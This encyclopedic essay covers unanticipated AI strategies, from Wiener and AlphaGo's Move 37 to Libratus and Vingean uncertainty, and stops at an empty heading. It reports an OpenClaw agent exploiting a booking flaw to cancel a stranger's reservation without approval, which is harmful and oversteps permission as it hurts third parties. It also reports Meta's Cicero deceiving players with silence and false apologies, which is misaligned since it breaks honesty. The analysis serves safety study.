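# Unanticipated AI strategies and the risks they pose in high-stakes settings

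## What counts as an unanticipated strategy

In artificial intelligence (AI), an unanticipated strategy is a way of pursuing a goal that a system finds for itself and that the people responsible for the system did not foresee. Systems find such strategies because they search through possible actions or learn by trial and error, and neither method limits them to what people have already tried. Engineers and scientists value this ability, which has produced new moves in board games and new ideas in mathematics, but it also makes the systems' behavior hard to predict. This matters most where one bad action could do great, irreversible harm, as in the control of nuclear weapons.

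### The gym waiting list

A small case from Australia in 2026 has most of the elements of an unanticipated strategy. A man whom press reports call Andrew found booking gym classes a chore and gave the job to OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model do tasks for its user without step-by-step instructions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and his copy of OpenClaw ran on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent first booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list.

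According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent then told Andrew that it had "tested" the flaw on the person in first position, that the cancellation had gone through, and that he had moved "from #4 to #3 already". Andrew asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't, and the stranger would have to rejoin behind everyone already waiting. Andrew then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier to report the flaw.

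An opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, retells this as a case of an agent doing exactly what its user wanted, with a twist. That is generous, since Andrew gained one place and immediately asked for the change to be undone. The story was first reported on 10 August 2026 by ABC News, the news service of Australia's public broadcaster. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covered it the same day on the technology site Engadget. Later versions departed from the original report. IBTimes UK wrote that Andrew took the vacated first place, which the agent's own message contradicts. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, issued a notice on 11 August that cites ABC and describes a removal from a waiting list that the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse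 (ASD, 2026). Everything known about the case comes from one news report about one man's exchange with his agent, so it is useful for illustrating definitions but is poor evidence of how often agents behave this way.

### The basic terms

A strategy is a plan or rule that fixes what a system does in each situation; machine-learning researchers call it a policy. An objective is the quantity or goal that people train or tell a system to achieve. Andrew's stated objective was a higher place on the list. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, contrasts explicit objectives like this with the implicit goals of the person who sets them. In its example, a cleaning robot with the objective of minimising visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cabinets. Andrew presumably also wanted other members left alone, but he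 had not thought to say so.

Search means generating many candidate actions or plans, scoring them and keeping the best. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives a productive example, Anthropic's announcement that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. For a gym waiting list, a search might turn up sitting tight, watching for a free place, writing to the gym, and cancelling somebody else's booking. If the score counts only places gained for certain, cancelling somebody else's booking scores highest, though most people would never list it as an option.

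Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that learns to put away a mug by earning reward for bringing it closer to the sink and losing reward for breaking it. Nobody has to show the robot how to move its arm, so it may end up with a strategy no designer had in mind. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, describes it as a long accumulation of very small discoveries. The system tries variations, adopts whatever works against its current opponent, and builds on that, millions of times over. The best-known surprise from a system trained this way is Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled Go players, who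 took it for an operator's mistake.

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of text. A language-model agent combines such a model with tools, data and memory so that it can act as well as answer. According to guidance from May (ASD, 2026), people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent acts towards the goal over time, even when the objective is loose. Developers commonly train the underlying model on internet text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as coding. An agent can therefore learn a strategy in training or discover one by trying things with its tools. Andrew's agent found the missing check by probing the gym's system, so examining the model beforehand could not have revealed that flaw.

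### Unanticipated by whom

Whether a strategy counts as unanticipated depends on whose expectations one means. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden faced the same problem in defining creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative only in the psychological sense, because Shakespeare made the comparison first.

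Boden asks about the mind that produces the idea. For AI strategies, the observer's mind is the one that matters, and the gym case had several observers. Andrew, the operator, did not foresee the cancellation. The designers of the booking software displayed limits on the website but did not enforce them in the underlying system, which suggests that they expected customers to use only the website. The person who lost the place had no chance to foresee the cancellation, and IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told them why their booking disappeared. Computer security specialists, however, have long known missing permission checks as a common fault, so the cancellation was not historically new.

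A strategy is unanticipated if the system's designers and operators did not foresee it, even if someone else did. The definition depends on their foresight because they can put a safeguard in place. An outside expert who could have predicted the strategy provides no protection unless the prediction reaches the designers or operators.

Boden describes three kinds of surprise, which help explain how people might have known about a strategy in advance. Some events surprise because they are improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. Some ideas surprise because they fit a familiar way of thinking and nobody had noticed that they did; she compares this to turning off a motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along. Others seem impossible until they happen. The gym cancellation was a surprise of the second kind, because the booking system was already open to such requests before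 the agent sent one, and a programmer who looked could have found the gap.

Her definition also requires a creative idea to be valuable, a condition that AI strategies may not meet. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she observes that it is fairly easy to get a program to transform its own drawings, but hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to judge the results. In scientific work, such as the design of drug molecules, people can often state the criteria clearly enough. An agent's search keeps whatever scores highly on its objective, and the cancellation scored well on a measure that left out most of what Andrew cared about.

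Forecasts also vary in detail, and a general one can be enough for one precaution but useless for another. Months before the gym story, cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) had warned that agents might meet requests in unexpected ways or find technical loopholes, as ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports. ASD published that guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies had foreseen the kind of behaviour but not the particular act. The gym's supplier could not have worked out which check to add from a general warning about loopholes. But the warning did give a user in Andrew's position a reason to approve each action before the agent took it, which ASD recommended again in August.

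Legal liability can also depend on what the person knew. IBTimes UK lists three offences in Australia's Criminal Code that cover this kind of conduct, some of it punishable by up to ten years in prison. All three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked about a place in a gym class. No one has reported any charges.

### Errors, broken rules and fast progress

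A surprise from an AI system counts as an unanticipated strategy only if it is connected with the system's objective. A random error has no such connection. If the agent had booked a class on the wrong day, that would have been an error, as likely to set Andrew back as to help him. Boden compares mere randomness to shaking marbles in a bag, and argues that people keep a new combination of ideas only if some intelligible path links them. The cancellation had such a path because it left one fewer person ahead of Andrew. Chance may still produce the candidates for a strategy. Some evolutionary programs change their own rules at random, and selection of the best results turns an accident into a strategy. Engineers testing a system can estimate a rate of random error from a sample and allow for it. An effective strategy, however, tends to recur wherever the same opening exists, and may never show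 up in tests that lack the opening.

A known but forbidden action is not an unanticipated strategy. If Andrew had told the agent never to touch other people's bookings and it had done so anyway, he would have anticipated the action but failed to prevent it. Preventing it takes enforcement, through permissions, locks or supervision. An unanticipated strategy causes trouble earlier, when the rules are written, because nobody writes a rule against an action that has not occurred to them. In practice the two overlap. The agent's advance bookings broke a limit that the gym showed to its members, but the gym had not foreseen how the agent would break it.

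Surprise about the speed of AI progress concerns what systems can do and by when. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, mentioned friends in the field who expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. Someone who correctly predicted the date would still not have known which moves the machine would make.

### High-stakes settings

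A high-stakes setting is one where a single failure is severe and irreversible, so learning from mistakes is not an acceptable method. The gym case met only part of this definition. The agent could not reverse what it had done, but the damage was a lost place in a queue, and people could learn from the mistake. The supplier heard about the flaw, and IBTimes UK writes that the software now has one fewer weakness. A bank that sends a large sum to the wrong account has made a severe mistake, but it can often get the money back.

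Even when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, people can learn beforehand if they can rehearse safely. An airliner crash is both, but manufacturers learn a great deal from simulators and test flights before they carry passengers. Learning is harder when a realistic trial would itself be the disaster and a harmless trial would leave out what matters. In its May 2026 guidance, ASD tells organisations to introduce agents in small steps and confine them to low-risk tasks. This is sensible advice for a booking assistant, whose early mistakes do little harm, but it helps much less with a decision that arises only once and can't be tried first on a small scale.

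### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave his argument as a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* printed it in May 1960. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under its makers' control.

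His evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by a fixed formula and plays the move with the highest score. In modern notation, the simplest such score for a position *s* is

V(*s*) = w₁f₁(*s*) + w₂f₂(*s*) + … + wₙfₙ(*s*),

where each f measures a feature such as pieces gained or mobility, and each w is the weight that the feature carries. A learning machine adds another stage. From time to time it stops playing, goes through the record of past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to games won as opposed to games lost. Then it plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. They showed originality in tactics, "which may be quite unforeseen", and even in the weights themselves.

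This was thin evidence for a large claim. Wiener relied partly on the word of people who had played against the machines, and he conceded that the list of features remained rigid. The programs were also clumsy in the endgame because most used one strategy throughout the game. But the programmers had indeed chosen only what the machine could measure, not how it would weigh those measurements or what play would result.

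Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but they may do so long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if he understands cars. A switch that stops the machine is not enough, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

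This part of the argument applies to any machine that acts faster than its supervisors can respond, whether or not its strategy is original. Originality makes the problem worse because people can prepare a response to a known strategy in advance, but with a new one they have to work out what is happening as it happens. Andrew learned of the cancellation from a message sent after it had gone through.

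Wiener's gravest example was what was then called push-button war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would eventually decide when to push the button. Nobody could train them on real experience, because getting enough of it to be useful would probably wipe out humanity first. The techniques of war would also change so quickly that the experience would be out of date by the time there was enough of it. The machine would have to learn from war games, as human commanders do, so its strategy would depend on the games' rules for winning. If those rules didn't match what a country really wants, Wiener warned, the machine might well win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

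He concluded more generally that people who use a machine whose action is too "fast and irrevocable" for them to intervene had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Even if designers wrote scoring rules that captured a country's interests perfectly, the war machine would still enter its first real war with a strategy tested only in simulated ones.

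## How search and learning find strategies people have not used

The checkers programs that impressed Wiener adjusted the weights on a fixed list of features. AlphaGo learned most of its own features and found moves that professional players had ruled out. DeepMind published the design in detail, so outsiders can follow how a program that began by copying people came to play such moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A program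 can look mainly at promising moves, which requires an estimate of how promising each move is. It can also stop looking before the game ends, which requires an estimate of who is winning.

### From human games to self-play

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate strong Go players. Using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online server, the network learned to predict the move the player had made in each position. It predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions kept back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. For every legal move, the network gives a probability that a strong player would choose it. Such probabilities form a human reference distribution, a baseline for measuring how unusual a move is.

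DeepMind then copied the network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, with no reward during the game. After each batch of games, the training procedure changed the network's weights ρ according to

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(*a*|*s*) / ∂ρ,

where p(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gives to move *a* in position *s*, and z is the result for the player who made the move. In plain terms, the winner's moves become slightly more likely in similar positions and the loser's slightly less likely. Nothing in the rule refers to what a person would have done. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, the copy beat the original imitator more than 80% of the time.

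A second network learned to estimate who was winning. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results and judged new positions badly. They therefore generated more than 30 million games by computer. In each game, the imitating network played the opening moves, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The team trained the second network on only one position per game, the one immediately after the random move. DeepMind did this to make the data more varied. It also meant the network learned from positions that no player had deliberately aimed for, which seems like good preparation for judging moves an expert would never consider.

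### The selection rule

To choose a move in a real game, AlphaGo runs a large number of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible moves and replies. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest total of

value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

The value is the average result so far of the simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The prior is the probability that the network trained on human games assigns to the move. Total visits is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has tried less often. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there with the value network and also by playing out a fast, crude game to the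 end. It averages the two evaluations and updates the value of every move along the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it has visited most.

AlphaGo's search took its priors from the network trained to imitate human players, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better this way. They suggest this was presumably because people pick a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So the search started out favoring moves that people were likely to play, and the second term in the formula determined how far it strayed from them.

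An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Let c = 1. The favourite has a prior of 0.6. A very unusual move has a prior of 0.0001 and starts with a value 0.05 lower, which corresponds to 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning. Suppose that almost all simulations so far have gone to the favourite. After 10,000 of them, the bonus for the unusual move is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, much too small to close the gap. The program first tries the move when the number of simulations N satisfies

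0.0001 × √N = 0.05 + 0.6 / √N,

which happens at about 262,000. The same calculation with other priors gives the following.

| Prior of the unusual move | Simulations before its first trial |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 110 |
| 0.001 | 3,600 |
| 0.0001 | about 262,000 |
| 0.00001 | about 25 million |

For very small priors, N is close to (gap / (c × prior))², so reaching a move that people are ten times less likely to play takes about a hundred times as much search. The amount of search also depends strongly on c, which the designers choose. AlphaGo used c = 5 in October 2015, when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. At that value, the search first tries the move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 20,000 simulations. On an empty board, AlphaGo could play out roughly 1,000 fast games a second on each of its 40 processor threads, so even 262,000 simulations might take only several seconds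 if nothing else slowed them down.

After its first trial, a move must still keep a good average value as the search explores the opponent's best replies, and it must overtake the most-visited move before it is played. A low prior delays a good move, while a bad move gets few further visits once it has been tried.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world championships. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit by AlphaGo, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn early that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth.

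Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Information theory measures surprise in bits, as log₂(1/p), so this is 13.3 bits, slightly more than a coin landing heads 13 times in a row. A move with a probability of 0.6 carries only 0.7 bits. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked Move 37 roughly 30 times as often as an expert would, which means experts actively avoided such moves. Fan Hui, a judge at the match, said so afterwards: "Normally humans, we never play this—because it's bad." The estimate is Google's own, for one position, and should be treated as rough. People can find such moves too, since Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him his only victory.

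Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, watched from DeepMind's London office. He told Dharna and colleagues that the co-worker explaining the games briefly stopped talking, and that the room spent the next hour or two unsure where the game was heading. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee resigned when he was a few points behind. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) quotes him as saying that he was "quite speechless" and had never felt he was leading.

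In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson suggests that AlphaGo's objective helps explain such moves. The reward was +1 for any win, whether by half a point or by fifty, so the program would take a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. People like to win by a lot, and they also use the size of their lead to judge roughly how safe it is. This usually works, but where it fails, a program that estimates the chance of winning directly will choose differently. This difference plausibly explains AlphaGo's general style, but nobody has shown that it explains Move 37, and Simpson claims only that it probably contributes.

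Move 37 was good and very surprising, but analysis with stronger Go programs suggests that it didn't turn the game, though Google DeepMind calls it pivotal and Simpson, citing later commentary, says that it decided the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a Go engine anyone can download, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. In *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a participant who identifies himself as KataGo's main developer writes that the evaluation of the position hardly changes over Move 37 and the two or three moves around it. He adds that both players had other options that were about equally good, and that Lee's reply was fine. These are forum comments, but anyone with the software can check them.

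The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25% before any search. In the example above, a program with that prior would try the move by the third simulation. So a program can reach an unusual move by two routes. It can start from patterns in human play and search far enough to find moves outside them, or it can learn from so much self-play that its network favours the move before searching. The developer adds that a program doesn't find Move 37 by calculating tactics, because there are no critical tactics around it to solve. Instead, the program has to judge which positions will turn out well 50 or 100 moves later.

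### Discarding human conventions

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, had no human games to learn from. Simpson reports that it played itself 4.9 million times and then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. Dharna and colleagues cite an interview in which David Silver described a 40-day training run. AlphaGo Zero first discovered the joseki that people play, which are set corner sequences that human players have refined over a very long time. Later it dropped some of them for its own variations, which people hadn't known and which top players now study and use.

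The program arrived at the human corner sequences without having seen any, which suggests that self-play was picking out what works in Go. Only then did it move past them. If it had played strange corners from the beginning, an observer might have attributed them to a quirk of its training. This account is not independent, however, because Silver was describing his own program.

Reinforcement learning has also rediscovered human ideas in much smaller systems. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Programs that learn separately usually end up defecting every time. Dharna and colleagues describe LOLA, a 2018 method in which each program accounts for how its moves will change what its opponent learns. To its designers' surprise,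 LOLA programs arrived at tit-for-tat, the well-known strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A successor from 2022, M-FOS, found a way to extort an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. Game theorists had published that strategy only about a decade earlier, and M-FOS had no access to their work. Whether a strategy is historically new, in Boden's sense, can therefore depend on when a program finds it, even if the process that finds it is the same.

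An AI's strategy can also surprise people when the action itself is familiar. Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Brown explains that with $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Professionals knew about these "overbets" but associated them with bad players who push in all their chips for no reason.

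A well-judged overbet is hard to answer. A player who calls a bet of B into a pot of P risks B to win P + B, so the call breaks even if the caller has the better hand with probability B / (P + 2B). For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, this is one third. For a $10,000 bet, it is just under one half. The bettor can therefore bluff with nearly half of the hands in such an overbet and still leave the opponent with no profitable response, and a wrong call costs a hundred times as much as it would against the $100 bet. Brown recalls professionals who held the second-best possible hand and sat thinking for five minutes. The players still lost even though his team gave them, at the end of each day, a record of every hand Libratus had held.

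The professionals had judged the overbet by the people who used it. The fifth-line shoulder hit likewise had a bad reputation because it usually turned out badly in human games. Rules of thumb like these save people from examining thousands of poor options, and they are mostly right. Some also depend on human limits that a machine doesn't share. Human pilots avoid head-on gunshots as too dangerous, for example, but an AI pilot favoured them in the simulated dogfights Simpson describes. A system trained only on results can keep the useful part of a rule and find the exceptions, if it gets enough practice and the results it trains on are the ones people care about.

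### What differs in language models

Like AlphaGo, a language model first learns to imitate people and then goes through reinforcement learning, but it imitates them at nearly everything they write about rather than at one game. AlphaGo Zero could skip imitation because it could play against itself and get a clear result from the first game. A language model that began with random strings of letters would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, so it would have no success to learn from. Training on human text makes the later reinforcement learning possible, and it also leaves human habits in the model.

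The reward also differs. The rules of Go define exactly whether each game is a win or a loss. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests can be scored almost as exactly. There is usually no easy and reliable way to score the result of a business plan or a piece of advice.

Some researchers think AI can generate new knowledge, while others think a trained model can only fill in the space between its training examples. Dharna and colleagues, who described the dispute as unresolved in 2026, take the first view, at least for systems trained by reward, and cite cases such as AlphaGo and Libratus. Those cases refute the general claim that machine learning only recombines what people have done. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the strongest case, AlphaGo Zero, had no human examples to recombine.

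A narrower disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, creates strategies that the imitating model did not have, or picks out strategies it could already produce and makes them common. The second view is plausible because AlphaGo's training rule can strengthen a move only if the network plays it. Similarly, a language model's solution can be rewarded only if the model produces it. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a certain solution, a hundred attempts will include it about 1% of the time, and ten thousand attempts about 63% of the time. Training that makes a model better on average can also leave it with less variety. DeepMind observed that AlphaGo's self-play network offered the search a narrower choice of moves than the imitating network did.

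But selection can make a large difference when a strategy has many steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model will complete it about one time in eight. People may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether to call this creation or selection. Under either name, a strategy absent from any realistic number of tests of the earlier model can be routine in the later one, and this is what matters to the people responsible for a system.

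Selection can produce a strategy that no single output reveals, as it did in Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero wrote messages to human players in ordinary English, and its designers tied those messages to its actual plans so that it would generally not lie. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, Cicero generated several honest messages at a time, and a filter rejected any that would hurt its position. When it was about to betray someone, every message failed the filter, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round, it often apologized and said it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human games, where people say the same thing after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating with Cicero, which was now in a better position. Although each message resembled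 what people write, the silence and the apology together worked as a deception.

Search can also be added to a language model without changing the model. The opening post of *what was so great about move 37* discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which the language model Gemini 2.0 generates many variations on the best solutions found so far to a mathematical problem. The system scores the variations and repeats the process. The post suggests that AlphaEvolve's advantage over mathematicians probably comes from working on a problem for a very long time, rather than from any insight that only a machine could have. If so, AlphaEvolve resembles AlphaGo's search more than its self-play, because it finds solutions that people had not reached by persistently generating and scoring human-like proposals. The 650 failed ideas in Anthropic's announcement about Claude also fit this description.

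Novelty is harder to establish for a language model than for a game-playing program. M-FOS could not have copied the extortion strategy, because it had never been exposed to it. A language model that proposed the same strategy might have been trained on the original papers, or on a forum post about them, and its developers might be unable to tell. This matters less to an operator than to someone studying originality, because a strategy copied from an obscure document can be just as unanticipated as a new one.

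### How surprise fades

People also learn from these systems. Lanctot points to a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues on human Go players after AlphaGo. Dharna and colleagues summarise it as showing that players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. AlphaGo's influence therefore went beyond the particular moves it played, because people became more willing to depart from convention themselves. Brown says that professional poker players now routinely train with programs, and that overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

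A figure such as 13.3 bits is therefore specific to its time, because it measures Move 37 against the habits of players in 2016. Measured against KataGo's prior of 25%, the same move carries 2 bits. KataGo is a program, so its prior can't replace a sample of today's professionals. But professionals have practised against programs like it for years, and KataGo's developer thinks this has reshaped their intuition.

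He is less sure that the new moves themselves matter much to human results. A small advantage in the opening matters between two top programs, but people make larger mistakes later in the game that outweigh it. He thinks players have probably gained more from strong programs that correct their errors quickly and consistently. This is a reason for caution about the wider lesson, because Go players could replay positions thousands of times without harm, and catching up still took them years. He also notes that strong programs have since produced other surprises that affected professional play much more than Move 37 did.

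## Why a system's success can be easier to predict than its actions

A Go professional who has practised against KataGo for years can't say for certain where it will play next, but can be almost sure of losing to it. Writers on AI safety call this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result it will reach. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that such a character wins, but can't work out in detail how.

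### The argument from a stronger player

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose a person can name, in every position, the exact move that Deep Blue would make.
2. That person can play the named move in their own games.
3. They would then play exactly as Deep Blue does, and so equally well.
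4. But Deep Blue plays better than they do.
5. So there are positions in which they can't name its move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online collection of articles on AI safety, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Someone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore can't foresee its moves without a machine's help. Whoever approves the design of such a system, whether a person or a program designing its own successor, must do so without knowing exactly what the system will do.

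The argument shows only that the person must sometimes predict wrongly, not how often. Many chess moves are easy to foresee, such as recapturing a piece. Someone who played by predicting Deep Blue's moves, with a 95% chance of being right on each, would predict every move correctly in about 13% of 40-move games (0.95⁴⁰). In the other games, they would play at least one move that Deep Blue would not have played, and one bad move can be enough to lose against a strong opponent.

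### Uncertainty about moves and about results

The surprise of a single move, as calculated for Move 37, is log₂(1/p). The average surprise that an observer should expect is the entropy,

H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. White has 20 legal first moves in chess. An observer who thinks them all equally likely has log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits of uncertainty about the move. If the same observer gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning, the uncertainty about whether it wins is only 0.08 bits. Someone who stayed as unsure as this for 40 moves would have about 173 bits of uncertainty about the moves and still only 0.08 about the result.

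An observer can be unsure which move Deep Blue will make and still expect it to win, because its choice depends on which move is good. The observer's probabilities for single moves leave out this dependence. Suppose a second player picks moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer is equally unsure about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. If three times in a game only one of 20 moves avoids defeat, and the observer can't tell which, the random player has a 1 in 8,000 chance of surviving all three positions. Deep Blue, if it is good enough, finds the right move each time.

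An unexpected move is therefore probably a blunder if the random player makes it, but probably a good move that the observer had underrated if Deep Blue makes it. The Go players who thought Move 37 was an operator's mistake had read it as a blunder.

Someone who can't judge chess moves can still believe that Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that this belief is a prediction about who will win, since that person would make the same guesses about either man's next move. He compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict the arrival, given that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

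One reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path is also hard to foresee, even though everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, whereas an observer who has probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves must also know that he is trying to win to predict that he will. A third pointed out that a thermostat is similar to Kasparov. Its owner can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat responds to whatever the weather does. So predicting a system's success requires knowing its goal and that it is competent enough to reach it, but the competence doesn't have to be superhuman.

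### What the confidence leaves open

The passenger can count on reaching the airport, but has no similar assurance about the speed limit or other people's wing mirrors. Knowing the friend's goal and skill gives confidence about the arrival only. In terms of entropy,

H(result, side effects) = H(result) + H(side effects | result).

The second term is the uncertainty about side effects that remains once the result is known. Suppose a strategy might or might not affect each of ten things that the objective doesn't include. If the chance of success is 99%, the first term is only 0.08 bits, but the second can be as high as 10 bits, which corresponds to 1,024 equally likely combinations of side effects.

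In chess and Go, nobody minds which moves a program uses to win. In the gym case, the way the agent reached its goal caused the trouble. A friend of Andrew's might have correctly predicted that a capable agent would get him a higher place on the waiting list, but that prediction doesn't cover what happens to the other people on it. Greater competence doesn't make such effects easier to predict, since a better driver is more likely to catch the flight but also has more routes to choose from. In a high-stakes setting, one of the unmeasured effects may be severe and irreversible, as with Wiener's war machine, which wins on points but loses the country.

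Confidently predicting that a system will succeed requires knowing its goal and knowing that it is competent in the situation at hand. Kasparov's goal is clear from the rules of chess, but people may know an AI system's goal only vaguely, and a system trained on one objective may have learned to pursue something slightly different. Its competence also may not carry over to a new situation, just as a friend who drives well at home may get lost in another city.

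### Narrow and rich domains

Vinge's principle does not apply to a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. The board has nine squares, so the players can fill it in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, many of them equivalent by symmetry. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against a perfect machine. They may not know which of two equally good squares the machine will choose, but they can list every possible choice and see what follows from each.

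Yudkowsky (2015), in the Arbital entry *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The same system can be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

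In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, in strategies that people wouldn't expect to work even if they saw them in advance. Arbital compares this to showing someone from the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand cooling a house by running cool river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a way to do the same thing, because they don't know the physics behind it.

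An agent is hard to contain in a rich domain. *Rich domain*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to search for the best strategies. Second, its known mechanics don't let people easily prove that some event can't happen or some goal can't be reached. Chess as a purely logical game meets the first condition but largely fails the second, since people can easily prove that no sequence of legal moves will bribe the opponent. Chess in the real world meets both conditions. Even a tic-tac-toe machine would be playing in a rich domain if, in Arbital's far-fetched example, it could turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

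A system can surprise people even if it is less competent than they are overall, because it may search a part of the domain that they find difficult. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this kind. Andrew's agent is probably another example, since nothing in the story suggests that it was cleverer than a programmer who looked for the same flaw. People lose the ability to predict such a system's actions but gain no confidence that it will succeed.

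### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

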